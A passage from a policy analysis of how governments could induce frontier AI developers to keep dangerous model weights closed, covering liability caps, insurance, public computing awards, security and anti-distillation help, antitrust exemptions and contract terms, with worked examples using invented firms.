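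The California Senate Judiciary Committee's main objection was that companies take care partly because they expect to pay for carelessness. Once certified, they might stop looking for new dangers and do only the minimum needed to keep their certificates. Competing certifiers might also lower their standards to attract business.

The earlier example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose Tarn could halve the yearly chance of a $10 billion judgment, from 1% to 0.5%, by spending $20 million a year on safety. Without a cap, this would save an expected $50 million a year, more than the work would cost. With a cap of $1 billion, it would save only $5 million, so Tarn would have no financial reason to do it. The government would have kept the weights closed, but the yearly chance of a disaster would be 1% instead of 0.5%.

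A company with $2 billion in assets would not pay for this work even without a cap, because the work would save it only $10 million a year. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a lawsuit cannot make a company pay more than it has. Liability is therefore already a weak safeguard against the largest disasters, and protection from liability does the most harm when the company could have paid.

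Ball's proposal, the RISE Act and SB 3444 all withhold protection from reckless developers. This would deter a company from releasing a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous. But recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, so a company might avoid tests that could reveal risks. The Judiciary Committee raised a similar concern that companies using certified models would have reason not to look for dangers. An exception for recklessness works only if the law also requires developers to test their models.

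Audits could reveal whether a developer had done the tests and acted on the results. Under Ball's scheme, if the commission revoked a certifier's licence, every developer it had certified would lose its immunity. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers, but the commission might hesitate to expose several careful companies to lawsuits because of one careless competitor. A government can also require audits without offering anything in return, as Illinois has done. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have federal examiners inspect frontier developers but would not protect a developer from lawsuits, whatever the examiners found.

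A higher cap would also help. If Tarn remained responsible for the first $4 billion of any judgment, the $20 million of safety work would save it $20 million in expected damages, just enough to justify the cost. With the yearly chance down to 0.5%, the cap would still relieve Tarn of an expected $30 million a year. Over three years that comes to $90 million, less than the $150 million Tarn would gain by publishing, so the government would have to offer at least five years of protection or add another benefit. Real officials would not know these numbers, so they would have to set the cap cautiously and also rely on audits.

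### Raising liability for release

The government could make it clearer that developers must pay for harm done with models they publish, instead of lowering liability for closed models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophes such as more than $1 billion in property damage or 100 deaths. A developer that published weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving the model, or any model derived from it, for five years after release.

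The bill would also hold closed developers strictly liable, without the five-year limit, so it does not simply penalize publishing weights. But closed developers can monitor and restrict their models, which should make a catastrophe less likely. Open developers could not escape strict liability under the bill by arguing that they no longer controlled the model.

Suppose Tarn's yearly chance of a $10 billion judgment is 1% if it keeps the weights closed and 3% if it publishes them. Publishing then adds $200 million a year to its expected costs, or about $1 billion over five years, which is more than the $150 million it would gain. A company with $500 million in assets can't lose more than that, so publishing adds only about $50 million to its expected costs over five years. If that company also expected to gain $150 million from publishing, strict liability alone would not deter it.

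Compulsory insurance could fill this gap. If every frontier developer had to carry $2 billion of cover, an insurer using the same chances would charge about $20 million a year for a closed model and $60 million for an open one, before adding its costs and profit. For the open model, the insurer would have to collect all five years' premiums, about $300 million, before publication, because the danger would continue even if the developer stopped paying or went bankrupt.

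However, insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base these prices on. Ball describes how uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left vaccine manufacturers, day care providers and even local governments unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. If no insurer would cover open models, compulsory insurance would effectively ban publishing them. Even with affordable premiums, developers that published would be worse off than before, so higher liability is a deterrent rather than an inducement.

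The government could encourage developers to keep their dangerous models closed by selling cheap insurance against the largest losses only to those that do. Suppose Tarn covered the first $4 billion of any judgment and the government covered the next $6 billion for free. Tarn would receive the same $30 million a year in expected relief as under the higher cap and have the same reason to invest in safety. But victims would receive the full $10 billion, and taxpayers would bear the cost of keeping the weights closed.

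## Access to publicly funded computing

A government could give a company computing time on condition that it keeps dangerous weights closed. AI companies spend much of their money on computing, but the existing public schemes are too small to matter to the largest developers, and the EU has used its supercomputers to reward open release. Land and power for private data centres are worth far more, although the US government already offers both without any conditions on weights.

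### Chips, credits and sites

The simplest incentive a government can offer is time on a supercomputer that it owns or helped pay for. Officials usually measure this time in GPU hours. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU hour is one chip used for one hour. The government can stop a project on its own machine, but it has a fixed number of chips.

Credits for commercial clouds work like vouchers. Tarn would use a private provider's chips and the government would pay the bill. The government could buy as much computing as its budget allowed without building anything, but it would pay the market price.

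The government could also help Tarn build its own data centre by leasing it public land or arranging a power supply. Tarn would pay for the building and the chips, so this could cost the treasury very little.

### The main schemes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers free computing, data and software. NSF, the science agency that leads it, says NAIRR has supported more than 800 research projects since the pilot began in 2024. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* recommends it for training jobs that need hundreds of advanced chips. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR (Bruch, 2026).

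The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, connects the Energy Department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. By July 2026 the department had chosen 278 teams from thousands of applications and allocated $250 million to them, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). Argonne National Laboratory is to host the mission's Solstice, a planned system of 100,000 Nvidia chips that the laboratory's *Genesis Mission* page describes as still in early development.

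AI companies help supply both American schemes. NAIRR users can get credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from Genesis partners, including computing and access to models. A company that donates computing to a public scheme is unlikely to forgo a major release to get a share of the scheme's computing.

Britain's AI Research Resource gives users computing time but no money. Its two main machines are Isambard-AI and Zenith. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* lists 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI, the country's most powerful public computing facility. Zenith replaced an older machine on the scheme in October 2026. The government plans to expand the resource at least 20-fold by 2030 and has committed an extra £1 billion, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

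The European Union has 19 AI factories, which are support centres built around public supercomputers. LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories* explains that small AI companies can use them free and other industrial users can pay for access. The planned gigafactories, none of which exists yet, would be much larger. The Council of the EU (2025) envisages more than 100,000 advanced chips in each, compared with 25,000 in the largest AI factory's supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes up to seven sites. Companies would lead them, and public bodies would buy computing time from them. One group of bids was due on 3 December 2026, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for the other to February 2027.

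### What the time is worth

Suppose a chip rents for two dollars an hour. A government that gave Tarn 1,000 chips for a year would be giving it about $17.5 million:

1,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 = $17.52 million

At the same price, most public awards are worth much less. Britain's largest regular awards come from its *AI open access call* and from a separate programme for startups, which Sovereign AI's *Procurement* describes. IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025) gives the European maximum.

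| Computing | GPU hours | Value at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| British trial award | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| British startup award, maximum | 1 million | $2 million |
| British open access award, maximum | 1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| EU large-scale industrial award, maximum | 2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| 1,000 chips for a year | 8.8 million | $17.5 million |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 47.7 million | $95 million |
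| Enough to match Tarn's gain from publishing | 75 million | $150 million |

Giving Tarn exclusive use of Britain's most powerful public computer for a year would still fall $55 million short. A month of Solstice, which does not exist yet, would almost be enough.

The rental price is only a guide to what Tarn would give up for the time. Tarn might value the chips at far more than two dollars if it couldn't rent them anywhere, and would value them at less if it already had idle chips. In Britain, UKRI also lets public computing cover at most 25% of a large firm's costs when it is developing a product, so Tarn would have to spend at least three pounds of its own for every pound of public computing.

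The price also doesn't reflect what other users would lose. In three months, more than 200 British startups asked for a total of 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is more than Isambard-AI could supply in a year, even if every chip ran day and night.

### Whose decision the computing could change

Public computing is small compared with what frontier developers use or plan to use. Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*, puts the total power draw of the Energy Department's supercomputers at about 230 megawatts. One proposal, described below, is for private AI sites of at least 5 gigawatts, each of which would draw more than 20 times as much. $17.5 million is less than 0.01% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

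A startup is in a different position. Assume that a chip like those in Isambard-AI manages 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. A model at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations would then need

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 7 million GPU hours

or about $14 million of computing, not counting experiments and failed runs. The largest regular EU award would cover a third of it. Small firms already give something in return for less than that. Tarre (2026), in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*, reports that the London startup Cosine received 500,000 GPU hours to train a coding model, and that the programme's venture arm secured an option to join its next funding round.

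Publicly funded computing could plausibly persuade small open-weight developers to keep their weights closed. These developers are the least likely to have a dangerous model, but the computing could make them more likely to build one. A purchasing preference or a liability cap doesn't directly improve anyone's model, whereas 7 million GPU hours might let a startup train a more capable model than it could ever have afforded. If the startup then broke its promise to keep the weights closed, the public would be worse off than if the government had offered nothing.

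The government could reduce this risk by paying for chips used to serve customers instead of chips used to train models. A closed developer has to run its model for every customer, so a subsidy for that expense would be worth most to a company that stayed closed. Officials would have to check that the chips were not also used for training. Britain's scheme would need new rules because it supports only research and development.

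### Where a no-release condition would fit

In Britain's open access call, officials first check that each application is eligible. Applicants then review up to five of one another's proposals, judging scientific promise, ambition, need for the machine and how responsibly the applicants would do the work. Officials sort the applications into three tiers and give computing hours to the top tier first. A partial lottery helps decide among applications of similar merit until the hours run out.

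A promise to keep weights closed would fit better in the offer letter, which already contains the terms of the award, than in the scoring. Competing scientists are not well placed to judge whether a model might help someone make a pathogen, and a lottery could pass over the one company whose promise mattered. The American equivalent of the offer letter would be the standard agreements on model sharing, ownership and licensing that Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the Energy Department to write.

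Adding the condition to every award would leave applicants who now get computing without it worse off. To create an incentive instead, the government could keep ordinary awards unchanged and attach the condition only to additional computing hours or a faster application route. Europe already has a faster route for another purpose. Companies that have won certain EU innovation awards get priority and skip the evaluation, according to ADR Association (2025).

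Computing awards come before training, when nobody knows how capable the model will be, and this makes promises cheaper. Suppose Cairn, which would gain $50 million by publishing, sees a 5% chance that its next model will cross the danger line. A promise to withhold the model only if it crosses would cost Cairn an expected $2.5 million:

0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million

Britain's largest open access award, worth $2.8 million, would cover that. But if the model later crossed the line, Cairn would lose $50 million by keeping its promise, and it would already have used the computing. The government would then need another way to make Cairn keep it. As with purchasing, the promise would have to apply to all of Cairn's dangerous models, including any it trained elsewhere.

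### Federal land with security conditions

The United States came close to a bargain of this type in January 2025. In Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), President Biden directed the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three federal sites for frontier AI data centres. Companies would compete for leases and aim to run at full capacity by the end of 2027. They would pay every cost, including market rent and enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour. In return, they would get a suitable site and coordinated federal permitting.

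In return, a tenant had to follow government security standards for whatever it kept at the site, including model weights. It had to agree to test its models jointly with the government's AI Safety Institute, disclose its investors, and offer agencies access to its models for national security work. It also had to have a plan for selling spare computing capacity to startups on fair terms.

None of these terms stopped a tenant from publishing. Tarn could have protected its weights as required and then posted them online. In practice the terms would have suited closed developers better, because expensive protection against theft is mostly wasted on weights that a company plans to give away. The order also required officials to consider each applicant's plans for "commercializing or otherwise deploying" its weights. That would have given them some of the evidence they need to distinguish a company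 like Tarn from one like Alder, although the wording could favour wide release as easily as closure.

Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, after six months. The White House objected to its diversity and climate requirements (*President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025), but the revocation also removed its security terms. The replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), offers large data centre projects federal land and possible loans, grants and tax incentives, with no terms on model weights. By May 2026 the government expected companies to pay for their own power and grid upgrades, according to Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026), but it still asked for no commitments about models. To add a new no-release condition, the government would have to offer something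 extra, such as a reserved site with power already available.

### Special compute zones

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed a larger version of the exchange. The federal government would set up "Special Compute Zones" where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, with federal help on energy and permits. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, from rebuilding.tech, adds help with supply chains and financing power plants. In return, companies would have to protect their models against the best state-backed hackers.

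IFP argues that no company can afford this security alone. A developer that spends heavily on it falls behind competitors that don't, even though the whole country suffers if a powerful model is stolen. The government can offset that disadvantage by offering something every developer wants. Anthropic asked for much the same things in a 2025 report: quicker permits, new transmission lines, faster grid connections and the option of building on federal land.

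These benefits could be big enough to change a large company's decision. Suppose a zone let Tarn open a site with 100,000 chips six months early. At two dollars per chip-hour, the extra computing would be worth $876 million. If Tarn kept a fifth of that after its costs, it would gain about $175 million, which is more than the $150 million it expects from publishing.

IFP proposes the zones to prevent theft, and its plan does not include a no-release condition. Adding one would make sense, since publicly funded protection against foreign spies would achieve little if Tarn then released its weights for anyone to download. But the company that builds a data centre often just rents it out, so the promise not to release weights would have to come from the developer that trains its models there. The zones would have no effect on Cairn if it rented a few thousand chips elsewhere. They would also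 speed up the development of more powerful models, which is a serious drawback if the promise is weak.

### If the public pays, should the weights be public?

Many people would object that taxpayers should be able to use what they have paid for. If Tarn trains a model on a public machine and keeps it closed, the public pays for the computing and then pays Tarn to use the result. Other scientists can't examine the model properly, and Tarn's competitors, who also pay taxes, get nothing.

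The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) leaves the decision to release a model to its developer, but lists better access to computing among the ways to support open models. Europe's Frontier AI Grand Challenge goes further. It offered one winner up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing for a year to train a model of at least 400 billion parameters, and Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) lists open weights among the requirements. In June 2026 the prize went to EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026)). The challenge requires release rather than forbidding it, but it shows that a government can write terms about weights into a computing award.

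Switzerland is the hardest case for anyone who wants awards of public computing time to favour closed models. Mozilla recounts that a public consortium there trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. There was no private firm to compensate and there were no sales to protect. The purpose of the project was openness, which means a Swiss hospital or school could run the model on its own machines without depending on a foreign supplier. Requiring the model to stay closed would have removed most of what the public paid for.

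It would also have prevented very little harm, as far as anyone can tell. Mozilla's review covers 16 notable open releases, none with a full data recipe, so the Swiss model was apparently not among them. A rule that applied only to models above a set level of danger would probably not have restricted the Swiss model. Most publicly funded models could stay open under such a rule, and a scheme could even require openness except for models above that level.

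The exception is harder to defend when a public project does reach the frontier. The European contest calls for a model that can outperform the best in the world and requires its weights to be open. Its announcement mentions no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. If EUROPA succeeds, its members may have to publish weights that a careful company would withhold.

Public funding doesn't always lead to publication. The Genesis order calls for partnerships that "maximize public benefit", but also requires outside collaborators to respect classification and export controls. The public could still benefit from a closed model it helped fund. An earlier EU contest let winners either release their models for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. A developer above the line could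 likewise publish its methods where that was safe, and give public researchers free use of the model on its own servers. If the developer was a private company, the government could also take a stake in it, as Britain may do with Cosine.

Even under these terms, a Swiss researcher using a model on someone else's server could lose access to it and couldn't inspect it fully. Those limits seem worth accepting for a model that could help start a pandemic, but they are much harder to justify for one that is only better than its competitors at writing code. The scheme would therefore depend on tests that can distinguish the two kinds of model before the weights are due for release.

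## Help with security and with preventing copying

A government could offer companies help with security and with preventing copying in return for a promise not to publish their models' weights. A company that keeps this promise can still have its weights stolen, and a competitor can copy much of its model's ability by training another model on the answers. Help with security seems unusually well suited as an incentive, because a company that publishes its weights no longer needs anyone to guard them. But the companies that most want the help already keep their weights closed, and refusing it to the others would be risky for a government.

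### What theft does to a promise

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, which is hard but not impossible to copy out of a data centre. Toner runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board.

Attackers have already taken confidential information from AI companies and their suppliers. In 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company builds its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential files while working at Google, many of them about its AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Nobody is known to have taken model weights in these cases, but the data taken from Mercor was roughly as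 large as a leading model's weights.

Commey's formula for the average wait shows how much theft matters. In the earlier example, theft and imitation had a combined rate of 0.3 a year, and each of seven developers might publish an equivalent model at a rate of 0.1. Suppose better protection halves the 0.3.

| Developers that agree not to publish | Average wait with theft and imitation at 0.3 | Average wait with theft and imitation at 0.15 |
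|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 year | 1.2 years |
| Six of seven | 2.5 years | 4.0 years |
| All seven | 3.3 years | 6.7 years |

The seventh promise adds ten months if protection is poor and two years and eight months if it is better. Better protection adds only about nine weeks if all seven developers remain free to publish. The formula treats theft like publication, which overstates the harm when a spy agency keeps its copy to itself.

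### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND, an American research institute. Many people now use the report's scale to describe how well a developer guards its weights. A summary of the same name by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct methods of attack. The researchers estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations.

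The five levels correspond to the attackers a developer could stop. Level 1 stops amateurs. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes level 3 as protection against organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees. Level 5 is for developers that a state has made a priority target.

Later work has focused on level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt at detailed requirements for AI data centres where researchers must still be able to work productively. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Neither the draft standard nor the proposal is evidence that a developer has reached it.

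Guarding the weights also does not protect much of what a thief might want. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the methods developers use to improve their models, and finds 44 ways to attack. A company can lock up the files that contain its weights, but an employee can give away a method in a short conversation.

### What only a government can supply

A company can buy better locks, software and guards, but it can't buy everything it would need at level 5 of the standard, where the assumed attackers have expertise years ahead of anything publicly known.

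The most obvious gap in a company's own security is intelligence. A company sees only the attacks that reach its network, while a government may learn what a foreign service is planning, which tools it uses and which employees it has approached. Officials can also vet staff against records that private employers are not allowed to search. Ding's case shows why vetting matters, though it might not have caught an employee with no suspicious history.

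Government specialists could also test the company's defences, using methods that are likely to be closer to a foreign intelligence service's than a commercial tester's are. Only a government can prosecute thieves, impose sanctions on those who hire them, or lawfully disrupt their computers abroad.

American companies can't yet count on much of this help. The Trump administration planned a centre for sharing information about threats to AI, but in February a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency said there was no timeline for setting it up, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank.

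### Copying a model through its answers

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions and uses the answers to train another model. Researchers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for instance, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini ones.

American developers object when competitors copy their models. According to Toner, Anthropic reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might reach, so a company checking one account at a time could miss the pattern.

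Distillation does not give the student model the teacher's weights, and the student's developer still has to do the rest of the training. Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and says that public evidence does not settle how much it helps them. Others give it more weight. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that the American lead had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. If he is right, a closed American model helped produce one of the strongest open models, even though Fable's weights were kept secret.

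Developers of closed models want help finding these accounts and punishing whoever runs them. Their legal position is weak because American law does not allow copyright in AI outputs, as Tech Brew explains, so they have relied on their terms of service. Anthropic asked the government in July to act against "industrial-scale" distillation. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, already regards Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft, according to Axios.

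A rule strict enough to stop Moonshot might also catch an American startup that trains its model on the answers of another company's model. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that the July open letter defended distillation as a common technique. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Toner expects tighter monitoring to block some legitimate customers.

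### Whether the benefit selects its own recipients

Suppose a theft would cost Tarn $600 million in lost sales, and government help would cut the chance of one over the next three years from 40% to 10%. These figures are invented.

(0.40 − 0.10) × $600 million = $180 million

The help is worth $180 million to Tarn if it stays closed and nothing if it publishes. Tarn would gain only $150 million by publishing, so it would keep the weights closed even without a contract requiring it. If the government gave it $180 million in cash instead, Tarn could take the money and publish unless a contract stopped it. Help against distillation also loses its value once the weights are public, because a competitor can query its own copy of the model, leaving no suspicious accounts for Tarn to find. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk did not cover open weights, calling them "a whole other situation".

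The benefit deters firms that plan to take it and then publish their weights. But it doesn't exclude Alder and Birch, which would have stayed closed anyway and have at least as much reason to fear theft. The government hoped to find firms like Tarn, but an offer of better security will attract Alder and Birch first.

Anthropic and OpenAI would probably accept the help and carry on as before. Masnick notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. OpenAI told the Commerce Department in 2024 that keeping its flagship models on its own servers let it continue to study and reduce risks it discovered after launch.

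The money would still be useful, because a theft from Anthropic could do as much damage as a theft from Tarn. In the table above, the help moves every developer from the middle column towards the right-hand one, whatever it had planned to do with its weights. This is a good reason to pay for security, but it applies to every developer with a dangerous model, including those that make no promise.

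Meta is a harder case for the self-selection argument, because it could want help guarding Muse Wonder and still publish the next Muse Spark. Even an open model starts out closed, and Meta sold access to Muse Spark 1.2 for some months before publishing it. Help during that period would have been useful to Meta without delaying the release.

Even if the government agreed to protect only the models that Meta promised to withhold, vetted employees and a hardened data centre would protect everything in the building. Officials also could not easily threaten to stop helping if Meta published Muse Spark, because that would expose Muse Wonder to theft. When a firm publishes some models and guards others, the government therefore needs a written promise from it about named models, backed by some other benefit that officials could withdraw without putting the guarded models at risk.

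### Permission to share information about threats

Companies could spot distillation sooner if they pooled what they knew. The signs include network addresses, patterns of use and coded fingerprints of prompts, and each company sees only its own share of them. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing some of this information. But Meserole testified that antitrust law had made the forum's members cautious about discussing even how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

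Antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds, such as price fixing. They weigh most others case by case, so a company's lawyers can't be sure in advance whether an agreement is legal, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The labs have asked for clearer rules. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), for example, quotes Anthropic asking regulators for guidance.

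In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not obstruct sharing information about cyber threats, and Congress wrote an exemption into law the following year. An article in Just Security argues that AI companies also need a law, because a statement from federal agencies would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Its authors have an interest, since their institute advised the sponsors of the bill they recommend.

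That bill is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced on 23 July. It would let companies share information and help each other address specified dangers, including theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. It also covers joint limits on releasing models, which raise separate antitrust questions. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security, and would need internal controls to keep what it learned from being used for other purposes. Companies still could not exchange pricing information or divide up customers. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists Google among the supporters.

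Much of the opposition is to a broader request for permission to slow AI development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports on the administration's response, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Sharing a list of suspicious accounts is much easier to defend and may need less new law than the labs suggest. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's assessment from September, Miller finds more room for joint safety work under existing rules than the debate implies.

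The bill does not distinguish between open and closed developers, though the companies that gain most from its exemption are again the ones that sell closed models. Congress could limit the exemption to companies that keep their dangerous weights closed, which would cost the treasury almost nothing.

### The Manhattan Institute's opposite trade

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed requiring labs that claim the antitrust protection to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version passes an independent risk evaluation.

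The brief, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, starts from the popularity of Chinese open models. Any hosting company can run them, so competition pushes their price towards the cost of computing. American companies publish models irregularly, which makes it hard for other developers to plan around them. The leading labs keep even old models closed, partly because they fear distillation. The brief cites independent tests in which Chinese models were easier than American ones to hijack or persuade to ignore their safeguards. Regular American releases would give developers an alternative.

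The four invented firms show how the two trades differ. In the earlier example, publishing an older model would cost Alder and Birch $200 million each, while Cairn and Tarn were willing to publish one.

| Firms | Protection in return for closure | Protection in return for scheduled releases |
|---|---|---|
| Alder and Birch | Accept, no change | Accept if the protection is worth at least $200 million, and publish models they would have kept closed |
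| Cairn and Tarn | Accept if it is worth at least $50 million (Cairn) or $150 million (Tarn), and withhold models they would have published | Accept, little change |

Each trade rewards some firms for what they already do. The closure trade might persuade Meta to withhold a dangerous model. The Manhattan Institute's trade could persuade Anthropic and OpenAI to release older models, which would help startups and universities but would not delay a dangerous release by someone else. If labs value the protection enough, the Manhattan Institute's trade seems likely to change more firms' behaviour, since most leading American labs are closed. Three of them were sharing information without that protection in April, so they might decline. The government could make the trade more attractive by letting labs wait longer before each release, though developers would then get models further behind the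 Chinese ones.

Labs would lose less by releasing smaller models. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring them to publish small models that resemble their closed ones, so that outside researchers can study them. It cites research suggesting that safety methods developed on such models also work on much larger ones. The small models would help researchers but probably wouldn't draw many customers away from Kimi K3.

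A government could in principle combine the two trades by requiring a lab to withhold models above the danger line and publish older ones below it, as in the terms considered earlier. Every firm would then have to give something up, so more would refuse.

That would be a problem, because the public wants these companies to share information about attacks. If Chinese developers can distill any one of several similar American models, leaving even one company out of the group gives them a model to copy. Congress would probably do better to protect companies that share threat information without asking them to keep their weights closed or release them, and to bargain with benefits it can safely withhold.

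### What the help would cost

A developer that accepts security help relies on officials for classified warnings and staff clearances, so it has good reason to stay on friendly terms with them. An official who disliked the company's policies could delay either without giving a public reason. The June directive against Anthropic had already shown how suddenly the government could act against a closed developer.

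Companies might also lose some of their best staff to vetting, because many AI researchers are foreign nationals and officials could refuse to clear them. Protecting research methods as well as weights would require even more control, because people can remember methods. The government could limit vetting to the few employees who can copy the weights, and let anyone it rejected appeal to someone outside the agency.

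Government testers would learn how to break into the company, and an agency that also spies could use that knowledge. Foreign customers might reasonably worry that the agency would keep a way in for itself. A civilian agency could run the programme instead and require testers to report every flaw they found to the company, but foreign customers would still have to trust that agency.

If the government helps with security, taxpayers will be paying to protect private property whose owners keep the profits, although they will also be protecting themselves from whatever a thief might do with it. A sensible division would leave the company to pay for everything it can buy. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, frontier developers would be expected to secure their whole development environment and test their defences regularly, which would go some way towards this division. The government's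 share would be limited to intelligence, vetting, specialist testing and law enforcement, and it could charge for the testing.

Companies might also use the need for secrecy to justify telling the public less. Toner warns against this, and argues that the most useful disclosures, such as the results of safety tests, overlap very little with the secrets worth stealing. A company could therefore accept help guarding its weights and still publish its test results.

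## Writing the agreement and responding to a breach

Once a company and the government agree on a benefit, they have to write down what the company must not do, for how long, and what happens if it breaks the agreement. Nobody can recall published weights, so the most useful clauses take effect before publication.

Suppose the government offers Tarn the advance purchase commitment described earlier, worth $200 million of business a year for three years. Tarn would keep 30% as profit, or $60 million a year and $180 million in all. That is more than the $150 million it expects to gain by publishing during those years. All the figures for Tarn are invented.

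### Covered models and the meaning of release

The contract should name Tarn's spring model and also cover any other model from Tarn or an affiliate that independent testers place above the danger line.

A contract that forbade only public downloads would be too narrow, because Tarn could still send its weights to 5,000 registered customers. A better contract would define release as letting a copy of the model go somewhere Tarn can no longer count the copies, control who uses them and have them deleted.

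Lending weights to vetted researchers is the first difficulty. Some safety research needs the weights themselves, since an API doesn't show what happens inside a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would let registered users download some models below the frontier, but not frontier models. That caution seems right, since the Meta weights that leaked in 2023 had been available only to approved applicants. Tarn could instead give researchers accounts on machines that it or a government laboratory controls, which would not count as release.

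A bank that wants the model on its own servers is a closer call. The defunct Framework for AI Diffusion has some usable wording. BIS (2025), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would have required companies to keep covered weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. Where someone could extract the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, reviewed interface. For a four-terabyte model, the six-month rate is surprisingly low:

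4 trillion bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 250,000 bytes per second

A home internet connection is many times faster. If the bank's servers met these conditions and Tarn could still delete the copy, the contract could treat it as closed.

Suppose Tarn trains a smaller model on the covered model's answers and publishes that. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, vetoed in 2024, counted a model as a derivative if it was an unmodified copy, a modified copy or a copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but a distilled model is not a copy. New York's RAISE Act originally included models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopted California's definition of covered models instead.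 IRMI gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations, which a small distilled model would not reach. Banning every distilled model would stop Tarn from publishing harmless ones, so the contract should require testers to check each one against the danger line before Tarn publishes it.

An employee might also leak the weights. Tarn would have a reason to hide a leak if it lost everything after one, but without any penalty it could neglect security or even arrange a leak. The contract could let Tarn keep its deposit and past earnings if it had followed agreed security rules and reported the leak within 72 hours, New York's deadline for reporting safety incidents. After the leak, the government would pay only for the models that were still closed.

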